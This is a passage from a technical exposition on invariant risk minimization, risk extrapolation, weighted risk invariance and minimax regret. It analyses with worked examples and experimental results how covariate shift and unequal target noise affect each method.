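$$\text{ERM:}\quad\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2H}{\delta}\qquad\qquad\text{IRM:}\quad\max\Big\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{4H}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac2\delta\Big\}$$

The second term for IRM does not depend on $H$, so with many candidates the first term decides. The two requirements then differ only by $(8L^2/\nu^2)\ln2$. For a million candidates, with $L=L'=1$, $\nu=\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, ERM needs about 14,000 examples and IRM about 14,600. If we tighten the invariance requirement to $\epsilon=0.01$, the second term takes over and the figure for IRM rises to about 590,000. These are numbers that suffice, and either method may manage with fewer, so the result supports "no clear winner" without proving a tie. (For ERM,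 Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a sufficient number per environment that falls as environments are added, though never below a fixed minimum.)

Ahuja and colleagues checked the result on a version of Colored MNIST with pure covariate shift. They used noise-free labels, coloured each digit at random, and then kept or discarded the image depending on whether its colour agreed with its label. In the first training environment, they kept an image with probability 0.9 if the two agreed and 0.1 otherwise. These probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2 in the second training environment, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the test environment. Colour therefore correlates strongly with the label in training, and the correlation reverses at test, but colour adds no information about the label once the shape is known. IRM and ERM had similar test errors with training sets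 of 1,000 to 60,000 images. On three other versions, in which $P(Y\mid X)$ did change, IRM had the lower error. In one of these, where a hidden common cause linked colour and label, the errors were 45% for IRM and about 70% for ERM. Van Lith (2022), in *Can Invariant Risk Minimization resist the temptation of learning spurious correlations?*, likewise found in a simulation with ten-dimensional features that ERM already discards most of an irrelevant input when the shift is purely covariate.

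The comparison changes when covariate shift accompanies a spurious feature. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, studied shifts in the distribution of the invariant features, as when one hospital treats more smokers than another but smoking has the same relation to lung cancer in both. In a simulation with a large shift, IRM still relied on the spurious feature at their largest sample size, around 10,000 examples. They attribute this to the averaging in the IRM penalty. If a predictor violates invariance on only a few inputs, the violation barely changes the average gradient, so IRM needs many more examples to detect it. Covariate shift can therefore prevent IRM from finding the right predictor in a finite sample, even where it would do so with unlimited data.

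### When a change in the inputs does harm

Covariate shift poses little problem for a flexible model trained on plenty of data for every kind of input. The model's risk may rise because difficult inputs become more common, as in environment B of section 1, but no other predictor would do better. Krueger and colleagues name three situations in which the shift is a real problem.

The first is limited capacity. Suppose $Y=X^2$ without noise, $X$ is uniform between 0 and 1 in training, and the model can only fit a straight line. The best line is $x-\tfrac16$, with a mean squared error of 0.006. If the inputs move to the range from 1 to 2, its error rises to 1.34, while the best line for the new range, $3x-\tfrac{13}6$, again has an error of 0.006. The relation between $X$ and $Y$ has not changed, but the line fitted in training approximates it only where the training data were. IRM may do harm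 in such a case because there may be no useful straight line that satisfies its condition, as shown in section 2 for the same curve.

Limited data has a similar effect even on large networks. The waterbird network from section 3 fitted its training pictures perfectly but still did badly on the rare pictures of waterbirds on land. A shift towards such pictures raises the error rate even though a better predictor exists.

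In the third situation, the new environment contains inputs from a region that no training environment covers, and neither penalty helps. Every weighted sum of the training distributions, even with negative weights, gives these inputs zero probability, so the training risks contain no information about them. Wong and colleagues suggest that a model should at least report when an input's invariant features were rare in training.

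### Importance weighting and the missing test inputs

The classical remedy for covariate shift needs neither invariance nor equal risks. It multiplies the loss on each training example by the ratio

$$r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

Since $P(Y\mid X)$ is fixed, the weighted average loss in training equals the unweighted average loss at test. For environments A and B in section 1, the weights are 2 for $X=0$, 0.5 for $X=1$ and 1 for $X=2$. Weighting the data from A changes the error rate from 0.20 to $0.2\cdot2\cdot0.4+0.4\cdot0.5\cdot0.1+0.4\cdot1\cdot0.2=0.26$, which is the error rate in B. A model of limited capacity trained on the weighted loss will use its capacity to fit the inputs that are common at test.

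To compute the weights we need a sample of test inputs, but not their labels. In domain generalisation there is no such sample, so IRM and V-REx have to work without it.

Importance weighting is undefined for inputs that occur in the test environment but not in the training data. Large weights also make the estimate noisy. If a kind of input makes up 10% of the training data and 90% of the test data, its weight is 9 and the weight of everything else is 1/9. The usual formula for the effective sample size divides the number of examples by the average squared weight, which gives about 123 for 1,000 training examples.

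Some recent methods combine the two ideas. For example, *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) trains a network to estimate the density of the training inputs and penalises the variance of the risks across constructed environments.

### Two kinds of input and one answer

Equal risk can stand in for the missing test inputs if the test environment continues a trend that the training environments already show. The appendix of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* has a small example. Inputs are either "costly", with probability $q$, or "cheap". The model has to name the type but has so little capacity that it gives the same random answer to every input, "cheap" with probability $p$ and "costly" otherwise. (The text of the appendix has these two the other way round, but its formula fits only this reading.) Calling a cheap input costly incurs a loss of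 $u$, and calling a costly input cheap incurs a loss of $v$. The risk is

$$R_q(p)=(1-p)(1-q)\,u+p\,q\,v$$

Only $q$ differs between environments, so this is pure covariate shift. Let $u=2$, $v=4$, and let $q$ be 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments. The training risks are then

$$R_{0.1}(p)=1.8-1.4p,\qquad R_{0.2}(p)=1.6-0.8p$$

Both risks fall as $p$ rises, so ERM and group DRO give $p=1$, a model that always predicts "cheap". The training risks are then 0.4 and 0.8, but the risk in a new environment with $q=0.9$ is 3.6.

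The two training risks are equal only if $1.8-1.4p=1.6-0.8p$, which gives $p=\tfrac13$ and a risk of $\tfrac43$ in both. This risk is the same in every other environment too. We can write the formula as

$$R_q(p)=(1-p)\,u+q\,\big[p\,v-(1-p)\,u\big]$$

and at $p=u/(u+v)=\tfrac13$ the bracket is zero, so $q$ no longer matters. No other $p$ has a lower worst-case risk over all $q$. Group DRO would find this solution as well if one training environment had $q$ below a third and the other above it. Equal risk finds it from any two different values of $q$.

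This protection raises the average training risk from 0.6 to 1.33. Always answering "cheap" has a risk of $4q$, so the cautious answer is better only in environments where more than a third of the inputs are costly. A model that could tell the two types apart would have zero risk in every environment under any of the methods. Equal risk helps here because reducing one kind of error increases the other, and ERM balances the two according to how often each kind of input occurs in training.

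The same reasoning applies to a network that has to divide its capacity between two kinds of input. If their frequencies differ across environments, ERM and IRM favour the kind that is more common on average, while risk extrapolation pushes the network towards equal performance on both.

### Colored MNIST with unbalanced inputs

To test whether this advantage appears in a neural network, Krueger and colleagues added covariate shift to Colored MNIST. Colour still agrees with the label at different rates in the two training environments, so a good method has to cope with both kinds of shift. There are three variants, and in each a number $p$ controls the imbalance:

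- **Class imbalance:** $p$ is the share of the digits 0–4. This also changes how common each label is.
- **Digit imbalance:** $p$ is the share of the digits 1, 2, 6 and 7, with 0 and 5 removed from the dataset.
- **Colour imbalance:** red and green each come in two versions, and $p$ is the share of the first version.

At $p=0$ the two training environments share no digits (or no colour versions), and the shift weakens as $p$ rises towards 0.5. With the original settings of Arjovsky and colleagues, V-REx had higher test accuracy than IRM in all three variants.

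Those settings might have happened to suit IRM poorly, so Krueger and colleagues also drew 340 random combinations of network width, learning rate, weight decay, training length, penalty strength and penalty timing. They counted how often each method beat 50% test accuracy.

| Variant | p | IRM better than chance | V-REx better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | 0.1 | 0% | 4.4% |
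| Digit imbalance | 0.1 | 0% | 23.7% |
| Colour imbalance | 0.2 | 0% | 2.0% |

IRM failed in every trial, and V-REx failed in most. In two of the variants, V-REx succeeded in about 15 and 7 of the 340 settings, and someone without access to the test environment would have had little chance of finding those settings.

The order reversed at weak shift. In the appendix, a setting is satisfactory if it beats chance and its accuracy is higher in training than at test. The second requirement excludes degenerate rules such as answering the opposite of the colour. By this measure, IRM succeeded in more settings than V-REx when $p$ was high, because V-REx produced degenerate rules more often.

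Neither principle rules out using colour when the shift is extreme. In digit imbalance at $p=0$, each training environment has its own digits, so a representation that preserves the digit has no values in common between environments and satisfies IRM's condition trivially. A network that uses colour can also have equal risks. It could follow colour for the digits of the first environment, with an error rate of 20%, and for the digits of the second it could follow colour a third of the time and shape otherwise, with an error rate of $\tfrac13\cdot10\%+\tfrac23\cdot25\%=20\%$. Both rates are lower than the 25% of the shape rule. The argument in section 3 that equal risks exclude colour doesn't apply here, because it requires the digits to have the same distribution in both environments. The occasional successes of V-REx at strong shift are therefore probably due partly to the course of training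 as well as to the objective.

### Control tasks

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Covariate shift arises naturally because the agent's behaviour determines which situations it meets. The noise also varies between situations, since some are less predictable than others. Krueger and colleagues modified simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite to see which effect matters more.

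The agent observes a noisy version of the simulated body's state, along with a clean copy of one or two of the state's components multiplied by a factor $\eta$. This factor is 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and 3 at test. Part of the agent's network learns to predict the next three rewards from the observation and the next three actions, and the IRM or V-REx penalty applies to this prediction. The clean copy is more informative than the noisy state, but its relation to the reward depends on $\eta$, so it is a spurious feature.

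Krueger and colleagues tuned the penalties on one task, swinging up a pole on a cart, and evaluated them on two others, a walking body and a finger that spins an object, with ten runs each. V-REx collected more reward than IRM and ERM on both. The researchers take this as a sign that robustness to covariate shift outweighed the problem of unequal noise. But covariate shift and unequal noise always occur together in the experiment, so it can't separate their effects and shows only that V-REx tolerated the combination on these two tasks.

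### When some inputs are noisier than others

Unequal noise can be studied separately with another two-input example. Suppose the model can now tell the two kinds of input apart. The best possible loss is 0.1 on easy inputs and 0.4 on hard ones, because the target is more random given a hard input. Both numbers are the same in every environment. Easy inputs make up 80% of the first training environment and 20% of the second. The best predictor then has the risks

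$$0.8\cdot0.1+0.2\cdot0.4=0.16,\qquad0.2\cdot0.1+0.8\cdot0.4=0.34$$

It satisfies IRM's condition, because its predictions are right on average for both kinds of input in both environments. It violates equal risk. Let $a$ be a predictor's loss on easy inputs and $b$ its loss on hard ones. Equality requires

$$0.8a+0.2b=0.2a+0.8b$$

which means $a=b$. Since $b$ cannot go below 0.4, $a$ has to rise to 0.4. The average training risk goes from 0.25 to 0.40 and the hard inputs gain nothing. No future mixture of easy and hard inputs rewards this sacrifice either, because the best predictor's risk never exceeds 0.4 in any of them. Krueger and colleagues describe the cause directly: REx "does not distinguish between underfitting and inherent noise".

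A moderate penalty does not avoid the problem. The next table shows the results of applying V-REx with penalty strength $\beta$ to this example and to the earlier one with costly and cheap inputs.

| β | Costly/cheap: risk at q=0.9 | Easy/hard: loss on easy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–18 | 3.60 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1.75 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 1.37 | 0.39 |
| Infinite | 1.33 | 0.40 |

The penalty starts to help in the first example at $\beta\approx18.3$ and to do damage in the second at $\beta\approx18.5$. These values are close by coincidence, but they illustrate the difficulty. In both examples V-REx receives two unequal training risks, which are not enough to determine whether closing the gap between them would help.

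If a spurious feature is available, covariate shift can make V-REx not only lose accuracy needlessly but also penalise the invariant feature more heavily than the spurious one. A colour rule that is wrong 20% of the time in one environment and 25% in the other has a risk variance of about 0.0006. The best shape-based predictor above has a variance of 0.0081, about thirteen times as much. Wong and colleagues produced this effect on Colored MNIST. They made the rate of label flips depend on the digit and, in a second version, also gave each environment a different mix of digits. In a simplified form of the data with only two features, digit and colour, the V-REx penalty without covariate shift was 0 for a digit-based predictor and 0.0054 for a colour-based one. With covariate shift, it was 0.0011 for digit and 0.0004 for colour.

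On the images themselves, the test accuracies were as follows. The last row is their own method, weighted risk invariance (WRI).

| Method | Noise varies by digit | Noise and mix of digits both vary |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| IRM | 67.2 | 61.3 |
| V-REx | 67.4 | 58.2 |
| WRI | 75.1 | 74.7 |

V-REx lost 9 points when the mix of digits varied and IRM lost 6, but the standard errors in the second column reach almost 5 points, so it is uncertain which of the two lost more. WRI's advantage is large by comparison. Wong and colleagues tuned every method on data from the test environment, so all the figures are optimistic.

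### Comparing risks on the same mix of inputs

WRI removes the effect of the input distribution before it compares risks. For two environments $i$ and $j$, it weights each example from $i$ by the density that its invariant features have in $j$, and the other way round:

$$\mathbb E_i\big[p_j(x_{\text{inv}})\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big]=\mathbb E_j\big[p_i(x_{\text{inv}})\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

In the example with easy and hard inputs, the left side is $0.8\cdot0.2\,a+0.2\cdot0.8\,b$ and the right side is $0.2\cdot0.8\,a+0.8\cdot0.2\,b$. These are equal for any $a$ and $b$, so the predictor doesn't need a higher loss on easy inputs to satisfy the condition. A predictor that uses colour would generally still violate it, because its loss at a given $x_{\text{inv}}$ depends on how colour relates to the label in each environment. Wong and colleagues prove for a linear regression problem that a predictor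 which satisfies the condition ignores the spurious features if there are more environments than spurious features and the weighted environments are not degenerate.

Unlike importance weighting, this needs no test inputs, since it compares the training environments only with each other. But it needs the density of the invariant features, which are what the method is meant to find. The practical version alternates between training the predictor and estimating densities from its current representation, and is not guaranteed to converge. Weighting by the density of all the features is not a safe substitute in general because, as Wong and colleagues note, matching the full input distributions of two environments can make an invariant predictor look variable.

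Another repair is to make the penalty one-sided. As section 3 showed, the variance penalty raises the lower risk as well as reducing the higher one. If the higher risk is already at its irreducible level, the penalty can only raise the lower one. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, met this problem when they trained language models to respond to a request in the same way however it was phrased. A program can check answers to multiple-choice versions of a task, while open-ended versions depend on unreliable automated judges. The variance penalty could close the gap between the risks by making the model worse at multiple choice. They therefore use the risk on the checkable version as an anchor and penalise only the distance of the other risks from it, with no gradient through the anchor.

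With the first environment as the anchor, the one-sided penalty would not push the model away from the best predictor in the easy/hard example. It could not replace V-REx in general, though. In Colored MNIST, giving up colour means accepting a higher risk in the environment where colour works best, and a penalty anchored to that environment would never push the model to do this. The one-sided version is suitable when we know in advance which environment to trust.

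Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, keep an IRM-type gradient penalty and address covariate shift within each environment. A second network gives more weight to examples with a high loss or a large gradient, and these weights are used in both the training risk and the penalty. In their hardest artificial task, a spurious feature reversed at test and the features became much noisier. Averaged over three runs, worst-group accuracy was 68.4% when both the risk and the penalty were weighted and 60.5% when only the risk was. Emphasising difficult examples carries the same ambiguity as equalising risks, since an example may have a high loss because it is rare and informative or because its label is wrong. The method therefore includes a term that stops the weights from concentrating on a few examples.

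### Protection or waste

Whether equalising risk is worthwhile depends on why the risk is higher in one environment. It protects against a shift towards difficult inputs if those inputs may become much more frequent in use and the model could fit them better but has given up that fit to do better on more common ones, but it is wasteful if the loss on the difficult inputs is already as low as it can be.

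Training a separate model on only the difficult inputs can distinguish the two cases. The loss would fall from 4 to 0 on the costly inputs but stay at 0.4 on the noisy ones. The separate model has to be trained on one kind of input, not on one environment. In the first example, a model trained only on the second environment would still predict "cheap" every time, so it would not reveal the difference. The test also requires knowing which inputs are difficult and having enough of them to train on.

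## Target noise that differs between environments

In the example with easy and hard inputs, the target was noisier for some inputs than for others, but the noise at each input was the same in every environment. Now suppose the noise at the same input differs between environments, as when the same dose of a drug has a more variable effect on one hospital's patients than on another's.

Weighted risk invariance compares risks on the same mix of inputs, which corrects for covariate shift but not for differences in target noise. When the noise differs between environments, the best predictor has unequal risks even on identical inputs.

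### A cause, a target and an effect

Krueger and colleagues show what V-REx learns in this case by analysing the chain in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. With all coefficients equal to 1, the model is

$$X_1=N_1,\qquad Y=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+N_2$$

where the noise terms are independent, have mean zero and have variances $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. The predictor $b_1X_1+b_2X_2$ makes the error

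$$Y-b_1X_1-b_2X_2=(1-b_1-b_2)N_1+(1-b_2)N_Y-b_2N_2$$

and its mean squared error is therefore

$$R=(1-b_1-b_2)^2\sigma_1^2+(1-b_2)^2\sigma_Y^2+b_2^2\sigma_2^2$$

If only one variance differs between environments, the risks are equal only when the factor in front of that variance is zero. The previous section covered a change in $\sigma_1^2$, which leads to the ERM solution. If only $\sigma_2^2$ changes, $b_2$ must be zero. Minimising the rest then gives $b_1=1$, which is the causal model. If only $\sigma_Y^2$ changes, $b_2$ must be 1, and minimising the rest gives $b_1=0$. V-REx then discards the cause and predicts $Y$ entirely from its effect. (If $X_2$ responds to $Y$ with strength $w$ instead of 1, the coefficient becomes $1/w$.)

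Let $\sigma_1^2=\sigma_2^2=1$, and let the target noise have variance 1 in the first training environment and 4 in the second. The last column of the table shows the risk in a new environment where the target noise has variance 1 but the variance of the noise in $X_2$ has risen to 100.

| Predictor | Target noise 1 | Target noise 4 | Noise in X₂ rises to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ (causal) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
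| X₂ (anticausal) | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| ERM: 0.29 X₁ + 0.71 X₂ | 0.59 | 0.84 | 51.1 |

The anticausal predictor has the same risk in both training environments because $X_2$ is a copy of $Y$ that includes $Y$'s noise. The extra noise in the second environment passes into $X_2$ and does not increase the prediction error. The anticausal predictor also has a lower total risk than the causal one, so its V-REx objective is lower at every penalty strength. Increasing the penalty makes the fitted predictor steadily worse by reducing the weight on $X_1$, from 0.29 without a penalty to 0.13 at a penalty strength of 100 and 0.03 at 10,000. In the new environment, V-REx with a very strong penalty has about twice the risk of ERM.

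The failure occurs only when $X_2$ is an input. If $X_1$ were the only input, the two risks would differ by 3 whatever its coefficient, so the penalty would be a constant and V-REx would learn the causal model. Unequal target noise causes V-REx to fail because $X_2$, an effect of $Y$, lets the model predict the noise. Theorem 1 of the REx paper rules out this situation by assuming equal irreducible error. In Example 1 of the IRM paper, where the variances of $X_1$ and of the target noise rise together, V-REx with an unlimited penalty also learns a model that uses only $X_2$.

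### What IRM does with the same data

$X_1$ still satisfies IRM's condition, because the mean of $Y$ given $X_1$ is the same in both environments. The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ alone is $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/(\mathrm{Var}(Y)+1)$. The variance of $Y$ is 2 in the first environment and 5 in the second, which gives coefficients of $2/3$ and $5/6$, so $X_2$ does not satisfy the condition.

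The practical version gives the same answer. IRMv1's zero-gradient condition for an environment with target noise $s$ is

$$b_1^2+2b_1b_2+(2+s)\,b_2^2=b_1+(1+s)\,b_2$$

Subtracting the equation for $s=1$ from the one for $s=4$ leaves $b_2^2=b_2$, so $b_2$ is 0 or 1. With $b_2=1$ the equation becomes $b_1^2+b_1+1=0$, which has no real solution. With $b_2=0$, $b_1$ is either 0, which gives the zero predictor, or 1, which gives the causal model. The total risk is 7 for the zero predictor and 5 for the causal model, so IRMv1 selects the causal model.

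This advantage disappears if the noise in $Y$ and the noise in $X_2$ both rise from 1 to 4, because the best predictor is then $\tfrac12X_1+\tfrac12X_2$ in both environments. This predictor satisfies IRM's constraint, and IRM selects it over $X_1$ alone because its risk is lower. ERM selects it too. So does V-REx with a strong penalty, because no other linear predictor has a smaller gap between its risks in the two environments. All three methods would fail if the noise in $X_2$ later rose by itself.

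For binary labels, IRM does not tolerate any difference in noise between environments. Suppose shape gives the wrong label 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in another. The probability of the matching label given the shape is 0.9 in the first and 0.7 in the second, so shape fails IRM's condition too.

### Simulations with ten causes and ten effects

Krueger and colleagues compared the methods on the eight extended versions of Example 1 that Arjovsky and colleagues had designed. The training environments have 1,000 examples each and differ in a parameter $e$, which is 0.2, 2 or 5. A three-letter code identifies each version:

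- **F or P:** the model observes every relevant variable (F), or a hidden common cause also influences the inputs and the target (P).
- **O or E:** the noise in the effects of $Y$ has variance $e^2$ and the target noise is constant (O), or the target noise has variance $e^2$ and the noise in the effects is constant (E).
- **U or S:** the model receives the causes and effects separately (U), or scrambled by a rotation that mixes them (S).

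(Arjovsky and colleagues print the variances for O and E the other way round, but they call the target noise homoskedastic, or equal, in O and heteroskedastic, or unequal, in E. These names and the later results fit the description above.)

The table gives the mean squared error of the learned coefficients over seven runs, for the fully observed versions. The correct coefficients on the effects are zero.

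| Setting | Coefficients | IRM | REx | REx minus Var(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOU | Causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.82 |
| FOU | Effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.42 |
| FOS | Causes | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.92 |
| FEU | Causes | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| FEU | Effects | 0.10 | 19.15 | 1.04 |
| FES | Causes | 0.04 | 7.76 | 0.86 |

With equal target noise, IRM and REx both recover the coefficients almost exactly. With unequal target noise, REx's error on the effects is 19.15 in the unscrambled version and 7.76 in the scrambled version, while IRM's is 0.10 and 0.04. The versions with a hidden common cause show the same pattern. REx's very large error is plausible because the formula $1/w$ gives a large coefficient whenever an effect responds only weakly to $Y$.

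The table omits the errors for the effects in the scrambled settings because they are reported as zero for every method, even those that clearly fail. The scrambled figures for the causes are fairly close to the average of the two unscrambled figures (7.76 against an average of 9.6 for REx in the E setting), so they probably combine the errors for causes and effects.

### Subtracting the variance of the target

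The last column of the table shows an attempted fix. Krueger and colleagues subtracted a baseline $r_e$ from each risk, as in section 3, using the variance of $Y$ as the baseline. This reduced the largest errors under unequal target noise but left them far above IRM's, and it ruined the results under equal target noise, where REx had worked well without the baseline.

In the chain, the baseline is the variance of $Y$, $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_Y^2$, and the causal model's risk is $\sigma_Y^2$, so the risk minus the baseline is $-\sigma_1^2$. Subtracting this baseline therefore removes the noise but not the variance that $X_1$ explains, which may differ between environments.

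When only the target noise changes, as in the first example, the repair works. The causal model's adjusted risks are $1-2=-1$ and $4-5=-1$, while those of the anticausal model are $-1$ and $-4$. But suppose that the target noise stays at 1 and the variances of $X_1$ and of the noise in $X_2$ both rise from 1 to 4:

| Predictor | Risks | Variance of Y | Adjusted risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ (causal) | 1 and 1 | 2 and 5 | −1 and −4 |
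| X₂ (anticausal) | 1 and 4 | 2 and 5 | −1 and −1 |

Equal risk identifies the causal model when no baseline is subtracted. Subtracting the baseline equalises the anticausal model's risks instead, so V-REx with an unlimited penalty selects that model. The simulations extend Example 1, in which the spread of $X_1$ changes between environments. If that spread also changes in the O settings, this calculation explains why subtracting the variance of $Y$ made the results so much worse there.

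The right baseline for the chain is the target noise $\sigma_Y^2$ itself, which reduces the causal model's adjusted risk to zero in every environment. But $\sigma_Y^2$ is the lowest risk of any predictor that uses $X_1$ alone, so computing it requires knowing that $X_1$ is the invariant feature. IRM avoids this circle by recomputing the baseline for each candidate representation. We can write its condition as

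$$R_e(w\circ\Phi)-\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)=0\quad\text{for all }e$$

Both terms contain the noise that $\Phi$ cannot predict, so it cancels. However, this approach requires solving the two-level optimisation problem that IRMv1 was designed to avoid.

Krueger and colleagues left a suitable variant of REx to future work and argued that assuming no interventions on $Y$ is not too strict. Arjovsky and colleagues disagree, since they count changes in the noise of $Y$ as valid interventions. They add that a suitable baseline in the worst-case risk would remove the need to limit the variance of this noise. Equal noise would be a strong assumption to make without checking when measurements come from different hospitals or instruments.

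### Maximin effects

The variance of $Y$ comes from an earlier method that uses it for a different purpose. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, looked for a linear predictor that explains as much variance as possible in the environment where it explains least:

$$\max_b\ \min_e\ \big[\mathrm{Var}(Y_e)-R_e(b)\big]$$

The target has mean zero, so its variance is the risk of always predicting zero. If the lowest explained variance across environments is positive, the predictor has a lower risk than this in every environment. The method does not require the explained variance to be equal across environments, so it can use a baseline that would be misleading in REx.

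Meinshausen and Bühlmann assume that the inputs have the same distribution in every environment, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that the noise is uncorrelated with them. The noise then drops out of the objective. If environment $e$ has the coefficient vector $b_e$, the solution is the point in the convex hull of these vectors (the set of all their weighted averages) closest to the origin, where $b^\top\Sigma b$ is the squared distance from the origin to $b$.

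In one of their examples, the two inputs are independent with variance 1. The first true coefficient is always 1, and the second is uniformly distributed between −4 and 6. Pooled least squares uses the average coefficients $(1,1)$. Its explained variance is twice the true second coefficient, so it ranges from −8 to 12 with an average of 2. The possible coefficient vector closest to the origin is $(1,0)$, which explains a variance of 1 whatever the true second coefficient is.

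This result depends on using zero as the baseline. If we replaced zero with another predictor from the convex hull, such as pooled least squares, the method would return that predictor, because any other would do worse than it in some environment.

Maximin effects remove a feature whose coefficient changes sign between environments, but keep one whose coefficient changes only in size. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) treats this as an advantage, because a non-zero maximin effect indicates an association in the same direction in every environment, which suggests the feature may be useful for a new population. In the chain, however, the best predictor from both inputs gives $X_2$ a coefficient of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. Both are positive, so maximin effects keep the spurious feature.

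### Minimax regret

The regret of a predictor, also called its excess risk, uses the lowest achievable risk in each environment as the baseline:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_e(f)=R_e(f)-\min_{g\in\mathcal F}R_e(g)$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the set of predictors that the model can represent. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed minimising the largest regret in place of the largest risk.

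Their example has two environments. In the first, the target is always 0.1, and in the second it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The choice is between two constant predictions, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Prediction | Risk, first environment | Risk, second environment | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Group DRO chooses the prediction 0.6 because its worst risk is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. This choice raises the risk by 0.21 in the quiet environment and lowers it by 0.03 in the noisy one, where 0.25 of the risk is unavoidable. Minimax regret chooses 0.3. V-REx would also choose 0.6 if its penalty strength exceeded about 11.5, because that prediction has almost equal risks in the two environments.

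Regret is not always the better criterion. Agarwal and Zhang also describe three predictors with these risks, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number:

| Predictor | Risk, first environment | Risk, second environment | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5+ε | 0.4 | 0.5+ε |

Minimax regret selects B, although C is much better in the second environment and almost as good in the first. This happens because predictor A has zero risk in the first environment, which no predictor suitable for both environments can approach. Regret is measured against that zero risk, so tiny differences in the first environment determine the selection. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that overfitting can cause this in practice.

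Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, state precisely which noise the regret removes. Let $f_e(X)$ be the mean of $Y$ given all the inputs in environment $e$, and suppose that the model can represent it. With squared loss and a noise variance that depends only on the environment, the regret is

$$\mathrm{Regret}_e(f)=\mathbb E_e\big[(f_e(X)-f(X))^2\big]$$

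The noise variance does not appear, so minimising the largest regret gives the same predictor as minimising the largest risk on noiseless data.

They also prove that when a new environment is a mixture of the training ones, its regret is never larger than the largest training regret. This is because a single predictor cannot do better on the mixture than separate predictors, each tailored to one environment, would do on average. If the input distribution is the same everywhere, the guarantee extends to every environment whose conditional mean is a weighted average of the training conditional means, however noisy its target is. The same guarantee can fail for raw squared error, because the new environment may be noisier than any in training.

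In the formula above, however, the noise is the error that remains after predicting from all the inputs, including spurious ones. In the chain, the best predictor from $X_1$ and $X_2$ has risks of 0.5 and 0.8. The causal model's regrets are therefore 0.5 and 3.2, and minimax regret does not choose it. The next table compares methods on the same two training environments, with target noise 1 and 4.

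| Method | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Risk when noise in X₂ rises to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 0.20 | 0.80 | 64.0 |
| ERM | 0.29 | 0.71 | 51.1 |
| Minimax regret | 0.32 | 0.68 | 46.9 |
| Maximin effects | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25.3 |
| IRM | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Group DRO fits the noisy environment alone, maximin effects fit the quiet one alone, and minimax regret falls in between. The baselines cannot produce the negative weights of section 3, and every nonnegative weighting of these two environments favours a positive coefficient on $X_2$. Penalising the variance of the regrets does not help either. The minimax regret solution in the table has equal regrets in both environments, so V-REx with this baseline would select it too.

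Agarwal and Zhang interpret IRM itself as a limit on regret, in which the model minimises the pooled risk subject to a small regret in every environment. The original definition of IRM compares a predictor with others that use the same representation, whereas the regret compares it with every predictor in $\mathcal F$. With a tight limit, the regret version would reject the causal model in the chain.

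### Estimating the lowest achievable risk

To compute regrets, we have to find each environment's best predictor. Agarwal and Zhang analyse a version that estimates both terms of the regret from the same sample of $n$ examples. If no test distribution makes any example more than $B$ times as likely as it was in training, the learned predictor's largest regret exceeds the smallest possible value by order $B/\sqrt n$, or $B/n$ for squared loss and a convex set of predictors. Their algorithm repeatedly solves weighted ERM problems, and the computation required grows in proportion to the number of distributions and to $n^2$. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) is about reducing this computation.

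A large network that memorises its training data has a training loss near zero in every environment, however noisy the target is. If we used that loss as the baseline, the regret would be nearly equal to the risk. The baseline therefore has to come from held-out data, which is hard to set aside in environments with few examples.

In random forests, the baseline adds little complexity once we have estimated it. Freni and colleagues grow the trees as usual, then adjust the leaf values to minimise the largest risk. Switching from risk to regret only adds a constant to each environment's constraint, so the problem remains convex.

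*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) tests the idea on compressing data from several sources into a few dimensions, a task without a target variable. The experiment used five sources with different amounts of noise and measured the worst reconstruction error on new data without the extra noise. Minimising the largest regret gave results similar to those from noiseless training data, while the method based on raw reconstruction error did worse, even though the evaluation used raw error.

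The most detailed recent test on real data is medical. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, trained one model for groups of patients who had taken different tests. Some tests are more informative than others, so the lowest achievable loss differs between groups. The researchers estimated it in three steps:

1. Split each group's training data into folds and hold out one at a time. Choose a model type by a second cross-validation on the remaining folds, train it there, and measure its loss on the held-out fold.
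2. Average the held-out losses.
3. Subtract a margin that reflects the uncertainty of the average, because too high an estimate would hide a group's excess loss and give it too little weight in training.

Only differences between the groups' errors affect the solution, because an error that is the same for every group shifts all the excess losses equally. The same would be true of V-REx.

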